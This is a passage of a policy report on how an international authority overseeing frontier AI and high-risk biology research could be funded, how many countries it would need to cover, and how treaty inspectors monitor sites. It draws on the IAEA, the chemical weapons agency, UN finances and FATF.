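The largest payers have long tried to hold these budgets down. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (The Korea Times, 2026) recounts that from the 1960s the main Western contributors consulted privately in what became known as the Geneva Group. In the 1980s they began to insist on "zero real growth", under which a budget rises only with prices. Later they moved to "zero nominal growth", under which the budget does not rise, so inflation reduces its real value every year.

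The IAEA's budget for 2026 and 2027 follows the second rule. Its managers asked for an increase of 3.8 per cent a year to keep up with prices, but members refused, which cuts the agency's purchasing power by about 7 per cent over two years. Meanwhile, twenty countries have joined in the past decade, and the IAEA already applies safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material. It must also find donors for another €159.4 million of work listed for 2026 that its regular budget does not cover. Developing countries dislike this too. In a statement to the agency's budget committee, the G-77 and China (2026) pointed out that members had originally agreed on a method that allowed for inflation.

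The same would probably happen to a research authority. Its founders might agree on a generous budget, then hold it fixed while the number of AI chips and laboratories grew. Steinbruner and colleagues wanted the authority to have an "assured budget" matched to its duties. Few international agencies have ever had one.

### Members that do not pay

In January 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned governments that the organisation faced "imminent financial collapse". Members had left $1.57 billion of their regular dues unpaid at the end of 2025, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Most members, more than 150 of the 193, had paid in full, according to Macao News' *The UN is on the verge of financial collapse*. The United States owed $2.19 billion to the regular budget, $1.88 billion for current peacekeeping missions and $528 million for past ones. The next largest debt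 to the regular budget was Venezuela's, at $38 million, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*.

Venezuela had lost its vote in the General Assembly for falling two years behind on its dues. The same penalty would matter little to the United States, which would keep its veto in the Security Council. The penalty therefore works on small debtors, but the UN has very little leverage over the United States, whose unpaid dues could bankrupt the organization.

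An old accounting rule made the shortage worse. If members approved a budget of $100 million but paid only $80 million, officials spent only $80 million. The UN then had to treat the other $20 million as unspent and credit it against members' future dues, although it had never received the money. On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly agreed to a four-year trial in which the UN returns unspent funds only when it has the cash (Global Issues, *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received*, 2026). Any new authority should adopt the trial's rule from the start, but the rule does not bring in unpaid dues. Two days after the vote, officials were still warning that the UN could run out of money by the end of August (Louis, *UN risks going broke by August end*, 2026).

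The UN kept going by spending less. Its regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, $270 million less than the previous year's, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. The budget largely follows a plan to cut staff by nearly 19 per cent, according to Scoop's *General Assembly Approves $3.45 Billion UN Regular Budget For 2026* (2025). Officials also saved on cooling at the New York headquarters over the summer. Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* adds that the UN had started the year with no cash reserves, so every late payment directly affected its work.

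The inspection agencies have the same weakness. The United States and China together are due to pay about 45 per cent of the IAEA's regular budget, and The Korea Times reports that both have increasingly paid late. In June 2026 Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said it would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon. Smaller members are also behind, and the EU complained in a statement on the agency's finances, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*, that more than half of the members had not yet paid.

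The chemical weapons agency came closer to stopping work. In November 2026 its new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that it was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full dues. She told staff that she would pause operational activities in December, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). The agency might also have to interrupt the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. The shortfall is about €21 million, which any of its larger members could easily have covered.

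A month earlier, Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, had noted that the US government was reportedly limiting its funding to two leading non-proliferation agencies, even though the State Department had identified them as directly advancing "U.S. national security, economic interests, and global stability" (Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*). A government may value an agency's work and still not pay for it, especially if it expects others to make up the difference.

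Interruptions in funding do more damage to monitoring than to most public services. If the cameras in a laboratory are off for a month, inspectors cannot recover what happened there, and may have to recheck every freezer before they can vouch for the site again. A library that closes for a month can reopen with the same books. An authority would therefore need steadier funding the more it relied on continuous access.

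The states that paid the most would also have the most to hide. A government that disliked an investigation could slow it down by paying late, without expelling anyone or breaking the rules on access. Other members might suspect the motive but would find it hard to prove, since governments pay late for many ordinary reasons.

### Leaving, and paying to stay

In January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, nearly half of them part of the UN. The same month, the United States completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization, leaving about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025 unpaid.

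WHO's other members had expected this, and in May 2025 they agreed to raise their own dues by 20 per cent. Even so, WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and expected to lose more than a fifth of its staff. An agency can survive losing its largest contributor, but it becomes smaller, and the remaining members will replace only part of the lost funding.

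Governments can also withhold dues to bargain. In 1999 the US Congress agreed to pay $926 million of old UN debts on conditions that included a lower American share of the budget. The next year the General Assembly cut the maximum share from 25 to 22 per cent. Governments learned from this that a large debtor could obtain a discount. Members of a research authority might also expect concessions on its rules, such as weaker inspections or a higher limit on computing.

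### Dividing a $500 million bill

Suppose all 193 UN members joined an authority costing $500 million a year and split the bill according to the UN's current scale of assessments. The last two columns of the table show what each remaining member would owe to keep the budget at $500 million if one or both of the largest payers left.

| Payer | Share | Normal bill | If the United States leaves | If China leaves too |
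|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | $110 million | None | None |
| China | 20% | $100 million | $128 million | None |
| Japan | 6.9% | $35 million | $44 million | $60 million |
| Germany | 5.7% | $28 million | $36 million | $49 million |
| United Kingdom | 4.0% | $20 million | $26 million | $34 million |
| Each of the smallest payers | 0.001% | $5,000 | $6,400 | $8,600 |

If nobody made up the difference, the authority would have $390 million without the United States and $290 million without either country. Even $290 million is more than the IAEA spends on verification. Losing this funding would therefore not by itself force the authority to close, provided it had reserves for the first year and could reduce its staff in an orderly way.

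China's increase to $128 million would take its share above 25 per cent, over the UN's ceiling of 22 per cent for any member. If members kept the ceiling, China would pay $110 million and everyone else's bill would rise by about a third. Either way, China would become the largest payer and could reasonably ask for more senior posts, which would give American politicians another reason not to rejoin.

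Losing access to the American AI laboratories would matter much more than losing the $110 million. In some respects, a member that stayed without paying would be worse than one that left, because it would keep its seat on the governing body while the inspectors ran short of money.

Members could dispute the scale itself. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) adapts the UN's scale and raises the top share to 25 per cent. At that rate, the United States would pay $125 million for a $500 million authority. The nuclear agency has also charged poorer members less for inspections, an arrangement it calls "shielding" and has been phasing out since 2006. Thirty-two of its 180 members still pay extra to cover what remains of this relief. Poor countries with no dangerous laboratories would probably ask a research authority for similar relief.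 It would cost little, because their shares are so small, but it would make the authority depend even more on a few rich members.

### Charging the industry

The authority could depend less on governments by charging the companies it regulates. The best international precedent is a fund that compensates victims of oil spills from tankers. Since 1978, companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea have paid into it according to the tonnage they receive. Governments report how much oil each company received, and the fund's secretariat bills the companies directly. The fund therefore doesn't need any parliament to vote it money each year, but it can't bill companies when their government fails to file its report.

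For AI, a small levy on chips would raise enough money. A charge of $50 on each of 10 million chips would raise the whole $500 million. It would add less than 0.2 per cent to the price, which works out at about $31,000 per chip in the figures Scher and colleagues used. The levy would also be simple to collect, because only a few companies design or make the most advanced chips. But most of the designers are American, so the money would probably pass through the US Treasury or need American law to compel payment. The authority would avoid arguments over its annual budget but would still depend on the US government.

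It would also give the authority a bad incentive. An inspectorate funded by chip sales would lose income whenever it persuaded governments to limit those sales, and it might lose most of its income under the treaty to halt superintelligence. A charge on installed chips would be steadier, because someone would have to monitor them even when they were switched off.

A third possibility is to charge governments according to the size of the industry they host. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, already divides most of its budget among members by merchant fleet tonnage, so Panama and Liberia, which register many foreign-owned ships, are among its largest contributors. This seems fair, because the countries that create the work pay for it. For AI it would be a poor remedy, because the United States and China would owe an even larger share than they do on the UN scale.

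Biology has no equivalent of the chip factory. Many of the laboratories that most need watching belong to universities and governments, so a levy on the whole drug industry would make companies pay to monitor research they do not do. The companies would then expect a say in how strict the rules were.

### Fees for licences and inspections

The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency in Geneva, gets more than 90% of its income from fees, mostly from people and companies who use its system to apply for patents and trademarks abroad. It collects these fees itself, so late payments from governments barely affect it. This works because applicants want the service. A laboratory, by contrast, would want a licence only because the law required one, so income from licence fees would depend on national governments enforcing that law.

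Fees would suit a few rich AI developers, but they would be too high for laboratories doing the most dangerous biology. If 50 laboratories needed international approval, each would have to pay $10 million a year to raise $500 million. Universities would abandon the research or, in some cases, do it secretly. Even a modest fee would penalise laboratories that declared their work.

Fees also affect the regulator. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration to review their products. The agency used the money to hire more reviewers and reached decisions faster. Fees from all the industries it regulates, including medical devices and tobacco, now provide nearly half of its budget. Congress renews the drug fees every five years, after the agency has negotiated its performance targets with the industry, and critics worry that this has led the agency to treat drug companies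 as customers. The same pressure on a research authority would favour quick approvals, which could be dangerous if a project involved a vaccine-resistant virus.

The inspected state can pay instead of the laboratory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries that have chemical weapons must reimburse the cost of verifying that the weapons are destroyed, and Iraq's oil revenue paid for the inspections that the Security Council imposed. Charging the host is fair in principle, but a host that wants fewer inspections can delay the payment. The chemical weapons agency was short of cash in its early years partly because these reimbursements arrived late.

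### Gifts and endowments

Voluntary contributions are easier to start than dues because governments don't have to agree on what share each will pay. They provide about a third of the IAEA's income, but vary more than dues do. In 2024 the IAEA's revenue from members' dues rose by 2 per cent, while voluntary contributions of money fell by 11.4 per cent, or €31.9 million, according to the agency. Governments decide each year what to give, and aid budgets are among the first things they cut.

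Donors also decide how their money is spent. WHO has depended on voluntary contributions for most of its income, and donors have tied much of that money to particular diseases or programmes. A donor to a research authority could do the same by paying for inspections of a rival's laboratories but not its own. The authority could guard against this by accepting only unconditional gifts, but it would then receive fewer gifts.

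Private donors can still help with one-off expenses. In 2006 the investor Warren Buffett promised $50 million towards an international reserve of nuclear fuel under the IAEA's control, if governments provided another $100 million. They did, and the reserve received its fuel in 2019. In 2000 the media owner Ted Turner offered $34 million to cover the gap that the lower American share would leave in the UN's 2001 budget. But an authority that relied on rich donors every year could lose its funding if they changed their minds, and many of today's largest fortunes come from the technology companies it would inspect.

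An endowment would solve the problem of donors changing their minds, because they could not take the money back. If an authority could safely spend 4 per cent of its capital each year, it would need $12.5 billion to cover a $500 million budget. The United Nations University in Tokyo began with a promise of $100 million from Japan in the 1970s, and still relies on its endowment and new gifts. Nobody has endowed an inspectorate, and this one would need more than a hundred times what Japan promised.

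A smaller fund might be practical. Replacing only the American share would take an endowment of $2.75 billion, while a cash reserve of $110 million would cover that share for one year. Founding members would have considerable influence when writing the fund's rules, but much less afterwards. Withholding money is one of the few ways members can discipline an agency that abuses its powers, so an endowed authority would need stricter courts and auditors than one that had to request its budget every year.

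On balance, the most promising arrangement is ordinary dues, with a reserve large enough to replace the biggest payer's dues for a year, and a levy on AI chips if the chip-making countries agree to it. Fees and gifts could pay for extras such as training. All the large sums would still depend on government consent, but the reserve would give the authority more time to respond if a government stopped paying.

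### What would settle the question

Governments could learn most of what they need to know about cost from a trial. They could pay inspectors to monitor ten volunteer laboratories and two data centres for a year, and publish the accounts. This would replace the present guesses with a measured cost per site, and show how much more continuous filming costs than occasional visits.

Whether members would pay reliably is harder to test in advance, but the chemical weapons agency's funding already offers some evidence. Its treaty has 193 parties and its purpose is popular, yet it is about €21 million short. If the United States pays in full, or other members quickly cover the gap, a $500 million authority will look more plausible. If inspectors remain idle well into 2027, promises to fund a much larger and more intrusive body will deserve little trust.

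Negotiators could also ask founding members to deposit a year's dues before the authority opened and to top up the deposit whenever it ran low. The United States and China would together deposit $210 million, and neither could claim that it couldn't afford its share. If they refused, the obstacle would be their unwillingness to fund inspectors whom they could not stop by withholding money.

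## Whether every country could be covered

Supporters of a strong authority want it to reach every country because dangerous research can move to wherever the rules are weakest. Researchers do sometimes move for such reasons. In 2001, while President George W. Bush was deciding whether to limit federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, Roger Pedersen, a leading scientist in the field, left San Francisco for Cambridge in England. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train AI models on American chips in a data centre there. But both destinations already had what the work required, including biologists in Cambridge and chips in Malaysia. Most countries lack the staff and equipment for the most dangerous work, so a country does not become a haven just by staying out of a treaty.

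### The weakest-link problem

Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem, because as long as the virus circulated in one country, the others had to keep vaccinating.

Suppose that each of the 193 UN members has a 99 per cent chance of complying with a treaty, and that no member's behaviour affects another's. The chance that all of them comply is 0.99 to the power of 193, or about 14 per cent. On average, about two states would be breaking the rules. For a 90 per cent chance of full compliance, each state would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of complying.

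The assumption of independence leaves out how governments react to one another. At the other extreme, if they always acted together, all of them would comply 99 per cent of the time, and the treaty would collapse in the remaining 1 per cent. An AI race would probably be closer to this extreme, since a large country that broke the limits would give its rivals a reason to follow. Laboratory accidents are closer to independent events, because a faulty air filter in Brazil doesn't cause one in Sweden.

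The calculation also treats all states as equally reliable. Suppose instead that 183 of them have almost no relevant research and each have a 99.99 per cent chance of complying, while the other ten each have a 90 per cent chance. The chance that all 193 comply is then 34 per cent. Making the 183 perfectly reliable would raise it only to 35 per cent, but making the ten 99 per cent reliable would raise it to 89 per cent. An authority with limited staff should therefore concentrate on the few countries where a violation is most likely.

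Finally, most violations would not cause a catastrophe. If each state that broke the rules had a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing one, the total risk of catastrophe from all 193 states would be about 2 per cent, and halving the number of violators would roughly halve it. The 14 per cent figure is a strong argument against a plan that works only if everyone complies, but a much weaker one against a plan to make accidents rarer.

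The smallpox campaign succeeded despite the weakest-link problem. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, when the country was at war with Ethiopia. But vaccination was cheap, foreign donors helped pay for it, and no government wanted the disease to keep circulating. Frontier AI is a much harder case, because governments and companies expect large benefits from the work they would have to give up.

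### How many laboratories, and where

Far fewer than 193 countries have relevant laboratories, at least for the most dangerous pathogens. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* counted 69 maximum-containment (BSL-4) laboratories in 27 countries, of which 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned. Roughly half of those whose size was known had less floor space than a singles tennis court.

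King's College London also scored the 27 countries on their laws and policies. Twenty-one scored high on biosafety, which means preventing accidents, and 12 on biosecurity, which means preventing theft and misuse. Only Canada scored high on overseeing dual-use research; China and Russia scored zero. Seven countries scored high overall. The scores don't measure how careful a country's laboratories are or whether anyone enforces the rules.

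Even the number of laboratories is uncertain. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, cite one count of 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries and another, from the World Health Organization, of 43. They note that no comprehensive international register exists. Laboratories at the next level down (BSL-3) handle pathogens that can kill but may be treatable. The larger count also found 3,515 of these laboratories in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States. About 92 per cent of those countries had no guidelines on dual-use research of concern.

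An authority could not safely ignore the BSL-3 laboratories. Scientists have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus and made other pathogens more transmissible in BSL-3+ laboratories, which are BSL-3 laboratories with extra precautions. King's College London found 57 laboratories that described themselves as BSL-3+. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to declare their BSL-4 laboratories every year, but they don't have to declare BSL-3+ laboratories.

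Some of the gaps are in rich countries. According to *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, some American BSL-3 laboratories are not registered with the US government because their work falls outside its two main oversight programmes. A world authority would therefore have to start by finding the laboratories, even in the United States.

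The table applies the earlier calculation to different groups of countries, again assuming independence.

| States that must all comply | If each is 99% reliable | If each is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the United States and China) | 98% | 99.8% |
| 27 (BSL-4 laboratories, including planned ones) | 76% | 97% |
| 149 (BSL-3 laboratories) | 22% | 86% |
| 193 (all UN members) | 14% | 82% |

A country with one small laboratory also adds less to the risk of an accident than a country with a dozen large ones. *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases* uses the number and size of each country's high-containment laboratories, and its score for managing biological risks, to estimate its potential to be the source of a leak. Floor space is a sensible rough guide to the risk of accidents, since more space usually means more people and experiments. But deliberate misuse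 might need only one room, so floor space is a poor guide to that risk.

### Where the computing is

Large AI computing sites are more concentrated. In 2025 researchers at the University of Oxford found data centres specialised for AI in only 32 countries. Early that year, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers identified by Epoch AI, a research group, and China had about 15 per cent. These shares are approximate because Epoch AI's list covered only part of the world's total. People who want to build advanced AI are more widely spread. Rhodes and Kemp cite a 2017 survey that found 45 projects aiming at human-level AI, in 30 countries, but few of them could afford the computing that frontier training now takes.

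Chip production is even more concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia. It relies on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, knows how to build. South Korean and American companies make most of the specialised memory. China makes its own AI chips, but with older equipment. A handful of governments could therefore control the supply of advanced chips to nearly every country except China, without needing the buying countries to ratify a treaty.

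A UN body would have trouble covering Taiwan, which is not a UN member. Even if all 193 members joined, the authority would still lack the place where most of the chips are made. Taiwan's exclusion is also a problem in biology. Among the 27 countries and territories in the King's College survey, it had the seventh-best overall score for managing biological risks but the lowest for international engagement, because many of the relevant bodies exclude it. Any agreement on chips would need to let Taiwan take part in a way that Beijing could tolerate.

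Controlling supply also does little to restrain the suppliers. The United States and its allies could withhold chips from a country that refused inspection, but that would not show China that American companies were obeying the same limits. In March 2026 Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, called for global rules on AI and synthetic biology while opposing "the abuse of export controls", according to Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026). China might accept chip controls under a treaty that also bound the United States, but it is unlikely to help enforce controls that the United States runs alone.

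Monitoring would also have to cover the chips that companies have already sold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors would have to check that declared computing follows the rules, and that nobody is using undeclared computing, whether in a hidden data centre or in a large collection of chips scattered over many sites. A country outside the treaty declares nothing, so all its computing falls under the second, harder task. The methods the paper examines are for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and would not cover smaller ones.

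### How better methods weaken control points

Controls on chips become less effective as training methods improve. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits training to 10²⁴ operations and does not restrict runs below 10²². At the rate Epoch AI estimated, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in about four and a half years.

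This would greatly affect what small collections of chips could do. The draft lets anyone keep 16 H100 chips unmonitored. If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the 16 together would need five years to perform 10²⁴ operations but less than three weeks to perform 10²². The treaty could lower its thresholds, but monitors would then have to watch many more owners in many more countries. The draft's restrictions on research into better methods would have to reach everyone able to do that research, which is the problem that controlling chips was supposed to avoid.

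How much this matters depends on the kind of danger. If the danger comes from one project being ahead of all the others, monitoring enormous data centres may be enough, because the leading projects will probably still need them. But if any system above a fixed level of ability could cause a catastrophe, more and more places will be able to build one.

In biology, the nearest equivalent of the chip factory is the company that makes DNA to order. One careful supplier can check customers and orders from many countries, and the largest suppliers have screened orders voluntarily for years. But King's College London found rules on screening in only two of the 27 countries it studied. A customer refused by one company could try another that doesn't screen, so the weakest-link problem applies to suppliers too.

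This control point is also less durable than the one for chips. An advanced chip factory costs well over $10 billion and takes years to build, while a DNA company needs much less money and could open in many countries. Synthetic DNA has become much cheaper since the early 2000s, and some laboratories can now make short pieces with their own machines. Screening also can't stop misuse of a pathogen that a laboratory already has. Screening is still worth requiring because it is cheap and stops some dangerous orders, but it can't replace oversight of laboratories.

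### How close treaties have come to universal membership

Three weapons treaties have nearly universal membership. The party counts in the table are from VERTIC (2025), a London group that studies verification. The counts include a few parties that are not UN members, such as the Holy See, so a treaty can have 193 parties even though four UN members have not joined.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | Parties, July 2025 | UN members outside |
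|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 190 | India, Israel, North Korea (withdrew), Pakistan, South Sudan |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | 189 | Chad, Djibouti, Egypt, Eritrea, Haiti, Israel, Somalia, Syria |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | 193 | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, South Sudan |

The few countries outside these treaties include several that matter most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and every other state with nuclear weapons is outside it. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention only in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb Syrian forces. A research authority could therefore include 98 per cent of the world's states and still miss most of the danger it was set up to control.

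Other countries stay out for more ordinary reasons. South Sudan has been independent only since 2011. Kiribati, a small Pacific state, joined the Biological Weapons Convention in May 2025, 50 years after it took effect. Ministries in such countries have few lawyers and see little urgency in a treaty about weapons they will never make. Offering them legal help would add members at little cost, but would do little for safety.

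Important countries can also be slow to join. China and France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature, and both had nuclear weapons throughout. If the countries leading AI development took that long to join an AI treaty, it might take effect long after the systems it was meant to prevent had been built.

Customary international law offers another way to cover every country. It consists of rules that bind states because states have generally followed them and accepted them as law. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, has 147 parties, but as Rhodes and Kemp explain, states treat the ban as binding on all states. Such rules usually take a long time to form, and states do not yet have a custom of letting foreigners restrict research.

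Members also neglect duties they have accepted. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates the sale of conventional weapons, requires each party to report on how it carries out the treaty. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026) shows that by August 2026, 94 of the 116 parties whose first report was due had submitted one, and 23 of those reports were secret. Of the parties due to report on their trade in 2025, 61 per cent had done so. A research authority would ask for much more information, and more often.

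### A resolution that binds every state

Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted unanimously in 2004, is the best test of how well a duty binding every state works in practice. It requires governments to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups, partly by effectively controlling related materials.

The 1540 Committee (2025), which the Council created to follow up the resolution, told UN members that after 21 years, 185 states had reported on what they were doing and eight never had. Thirty-nine states had sent it voluntary action plans. The committee visited four states in about a year, all at their invitation.

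States that report to the 1540 Committee may still lack controls, and the gaps are largest in biology. In 2022 the committee's records contained 61 per cent of the possible measures on nuclear weapons, 58 per cent on chemical weapons and 50 per cent on biological weapons, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2022). The *1540 Matrices*, the tables that hold these records, list the measures each state has taken but do not assess whether it is complying or show, for example, whether its border guards would recognise a controlled pathogen.

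A lack of money and staff explains part of the shortfall. In August 2025 the committee's chairman told the Council that the committee had received 33 requests for help from 24 states, according to the United Nations' *9973rd Meeting (AM)*. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) reports that only six of the 11 members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had passed export control laws by early 2026. The committee was also short of people. At its annual briefing in March 2026, the United States had to speak for it because the Council had not yet appointed the year's chairs, and Council members asked for vacancies among its experts to be filled.

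The resolution has also had little effect on the oversight of lawful research. In the King's College survey, 20 of the 27 countries had at least two-thirds of the national laws and controls the survey counted under Resolution 1540. Only one had national legislation on dual-use research. Governments had passed laws to keep pathogens away from terrorists, as the resolution requires, but mostly did not restrict which experiments their own scientists chose to do.

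The Council could pass a similar resolution requiring every state to license its most dangerous laboratories. That would be faster than waiting for 193 ratifications, and would give reformers in each country a legal duty to cite. Some states would be slow to carry it out, as they have been with Resolution 1540. The five permanent members could also use their vetoes to keep it from covering their own military research.

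### Pressure through the banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has only 40 members. According to its *Consolidated assessment ratings*, however, it works with nine regional bodies, and 205 jurisdictions have committed to its recommendations. The UN has fewer members than that because it admits states, while FATF deals with jurisdictions, including Hong Kong and Taiwan. An authority that certified jurisdictions could include Taiwan in the same way.

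The Financial Action Task Force keeps a "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses and a "black list" of those that remain high-risk. According to Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025), the members must agree by consensus to add a country to the grey list or remove one. Uganda spent four years on that list.

Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of a country's national output. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries passed laws against terrorist financing sooner than similar unlisted countries. The pressure seems to change laws, including in countries that had no vote on the standards.

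Whether it reduces crime is much less clear. FATF reports that 76 per cent of countries have satisfactory laws and regulations, but acknowledges that many still struggle to act on them. In 2011 the UN's drugs and crime office estimated that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of the criminal money passing through the financial system. That estimate is old and uncertain, and nobody knows how much more crime there would have been without the rules. But the estimate shows that a country can pass its review while most of the forbidden activity continues.

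The pressure also falls unevenly. Eighty-seven countries have been on the grey list at some time, according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*. Of those on it in mid-2025, twelve were African and only three were in the Global North. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. North Korea and Iran have each spent years on the black list without meeting FATF's demands, because they had already lost most of their access to foreign banks.

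This kind of pressure would work best on middle-sized countries that need foreign investment, chips or laboratory supplies. It would bring many of them into a research authority faster than a treaty would. It would not work on the United States or China, and it might not work on an isolated government with a secret programme.

### How much coverage is enough

The three positions need very different amounts of coverage. If one small group could kill billions, as in Bostrom's worst case, a strong authority must reach every country where people have the skills and equipment to do it. Today that might mean a few dozen countries for the most dangerous biology, and the number will rise as the techniques spread. The treaty to halt superintelligence needs the United States, China and the chip makers from the start, and later every country that could host a large data centre.

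A narrow agency can begin with a few countries if it aims to prevent accidents, but it needs both the United States and China to slow an AI race. Critics prefer national laws and small agreements, which need the least consent but work only if dangerous research doesn't move to countries they don't cover.

If a dangerous project is three times as likely to cause an accident outside an agreement's member countries, the agreement reduces total risk as long as fewer than a third of the projects it stops restart elsewhere. Suppose it stops 40 projects, each carrying one unit of risk. If ten restart outside, they add 30 units, and total risk falls by ten. If 20 restart, they add 60 units, and total risk rises by 20. If projects are ten times as likely to cause an accident outside, the limit is a tenth.

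The next time a group of countries tightens its rules on a type of pathogen research, governments could measure whether projects move elsewhere by tracking publications, hiring and equipment orders in other countries for five years. If few projects moved, partial coverage would look good enough to prevent accidents, and governments would have no reason to wait for the last reluctant states. If many moved to places with weak oversight, supporters of universal rules would have evidence they now lack.

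For AI, the best sign of how many countries an agreement must cover would be how far developers outside it lag behind those inside. If chip controls kept outsiders several years behind, members could leave most countries out and still have time to respond. If outsiders kept matching older frontier systems with a few hundred chips, the controls would not give members enough time, and the agreement would need either many more members or a different way of detecting the work.

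## Who would run the monitoring and what inspectors could see

No country has ever freely given international staff continuous access to its science. The nearest case is Iraq in the 1990s, where the UN put cameras and resident inspectors into factories and laboratories after Iraq lost a war. Agencies that work by consent see much less. Their inspectors visit declared sites for a few days at a time, and their instruments monitor particular rooms and containers or pick up signals from a distance.

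### How nuclear inspectors work

Under IAEA safeguards, a government declares what nuclear material it has and reports when the material moves. Inspectors compare these accounts with the plant's own records, count and measure the material, and take samples. They seal containers so they can tell whether anyone has opened them, and point cameras at places such as the ponds where power stations keep spent fuel. The seals and cameras keep working after the inspectors leave, and the inspectors later check whether the seals, pictures and accounts agree.

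In 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 checks on site, verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and acquired more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). But inspectors are away from most sites most of the time. In 2023 they spent 14,302 days in the field, according to IAEA figures, or about 11 days for each of the roughly 1,300 sites. About 165 sites, or one in eight, sent the agency data remotely that year.

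Remote equipment has proved valuable where inspectors could not travel. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how cameras and sensors kept a record of nuclear material in Ukraine during the war. The agency has also begun to use software to review camera images, and had authorised it at seven Canadian facilities by mid-2025. Software suits this job because very little should move in a fuel store. But people in a biology laboratory handle tubes all day, and on film, transferring a harmless liquid looks much like transferring a dangerous one.

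For many countries, the IAEA identifies each route by which the government could obtain material for a bomb and estimates how long it would take. It gives the most attention to routes of two years or less. A research authority could rank laboratories in a similar way, although nobody can estimate the time needed to produce an unknown pathogen as accurately as the time needed to enrich uranium.

For its first three decades, the agency mostly checked that declared material was still in place. After Iraq's secret programme came to light, the agency's board asked it to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct (IAEA, 2013). Finding undeclared work requires wider access, which the Additional Protocol provides. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for tiny particles that reveal past work with uranium or plutonium. They seldom use these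 rights. In 2018, 183 of 3,011 checks were visits of this kind, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

The Additional Protocol also comes closer to monitoring research than any other widely accepted treaty. A government must declare research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds or controls, even if the work involves no nuclear material. But the protocol exempts theoretical and basic scientific research, which worries supporters of a research authority because a discovery may be dangerous before anyone has thought of a use for it.

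By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had brought an Additional Protocol into force. The protocol affects what the agency can conclude. For 2025, it concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states was in peaceful use. It was still evaluating whether 63 other states with both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol had undeclared material, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Inspectors can also lose access suddenly. As of November 2026, Iran had not let them return to any of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

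### Listening from outside

The test-ban organisation monitors the whole world continuously without entering laboratories. Its treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations, most of which are working. Seismometers detect shaking in the ground, underwater microphones record sound in the oceans, and other instruments detect very low-pitched sound in the air or radioactive particles and gases. The stations send their data to Vienna, where analysts distinguish explosions from earthquakes. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests, including the first, in 2006, which was less than a tenth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

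Every country that has signed the treaty can receive the raw data as well as the analysts' findings, so a government that doubts the staff in Vienna can ask its own seismologists to check the findings. The arrangement works even though the treaty is not in force.

Distant instruments can detect a nuclear explosion because it releases energy that nobody can contain, but an experiment that makes a virus more transmissible gives off nothing they could detect. Testing sewage or air for unusual genetic material might reveal a pathogen, but only after it had escaped from the laboratory. AI is a little easier to monitor from a distance, because a large data centre uses a lot of power and gives off heat that satellites can sometimes see. Inspectors could tell from those signs that computers were running, but could learn very little about the program.

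### Chemical plants

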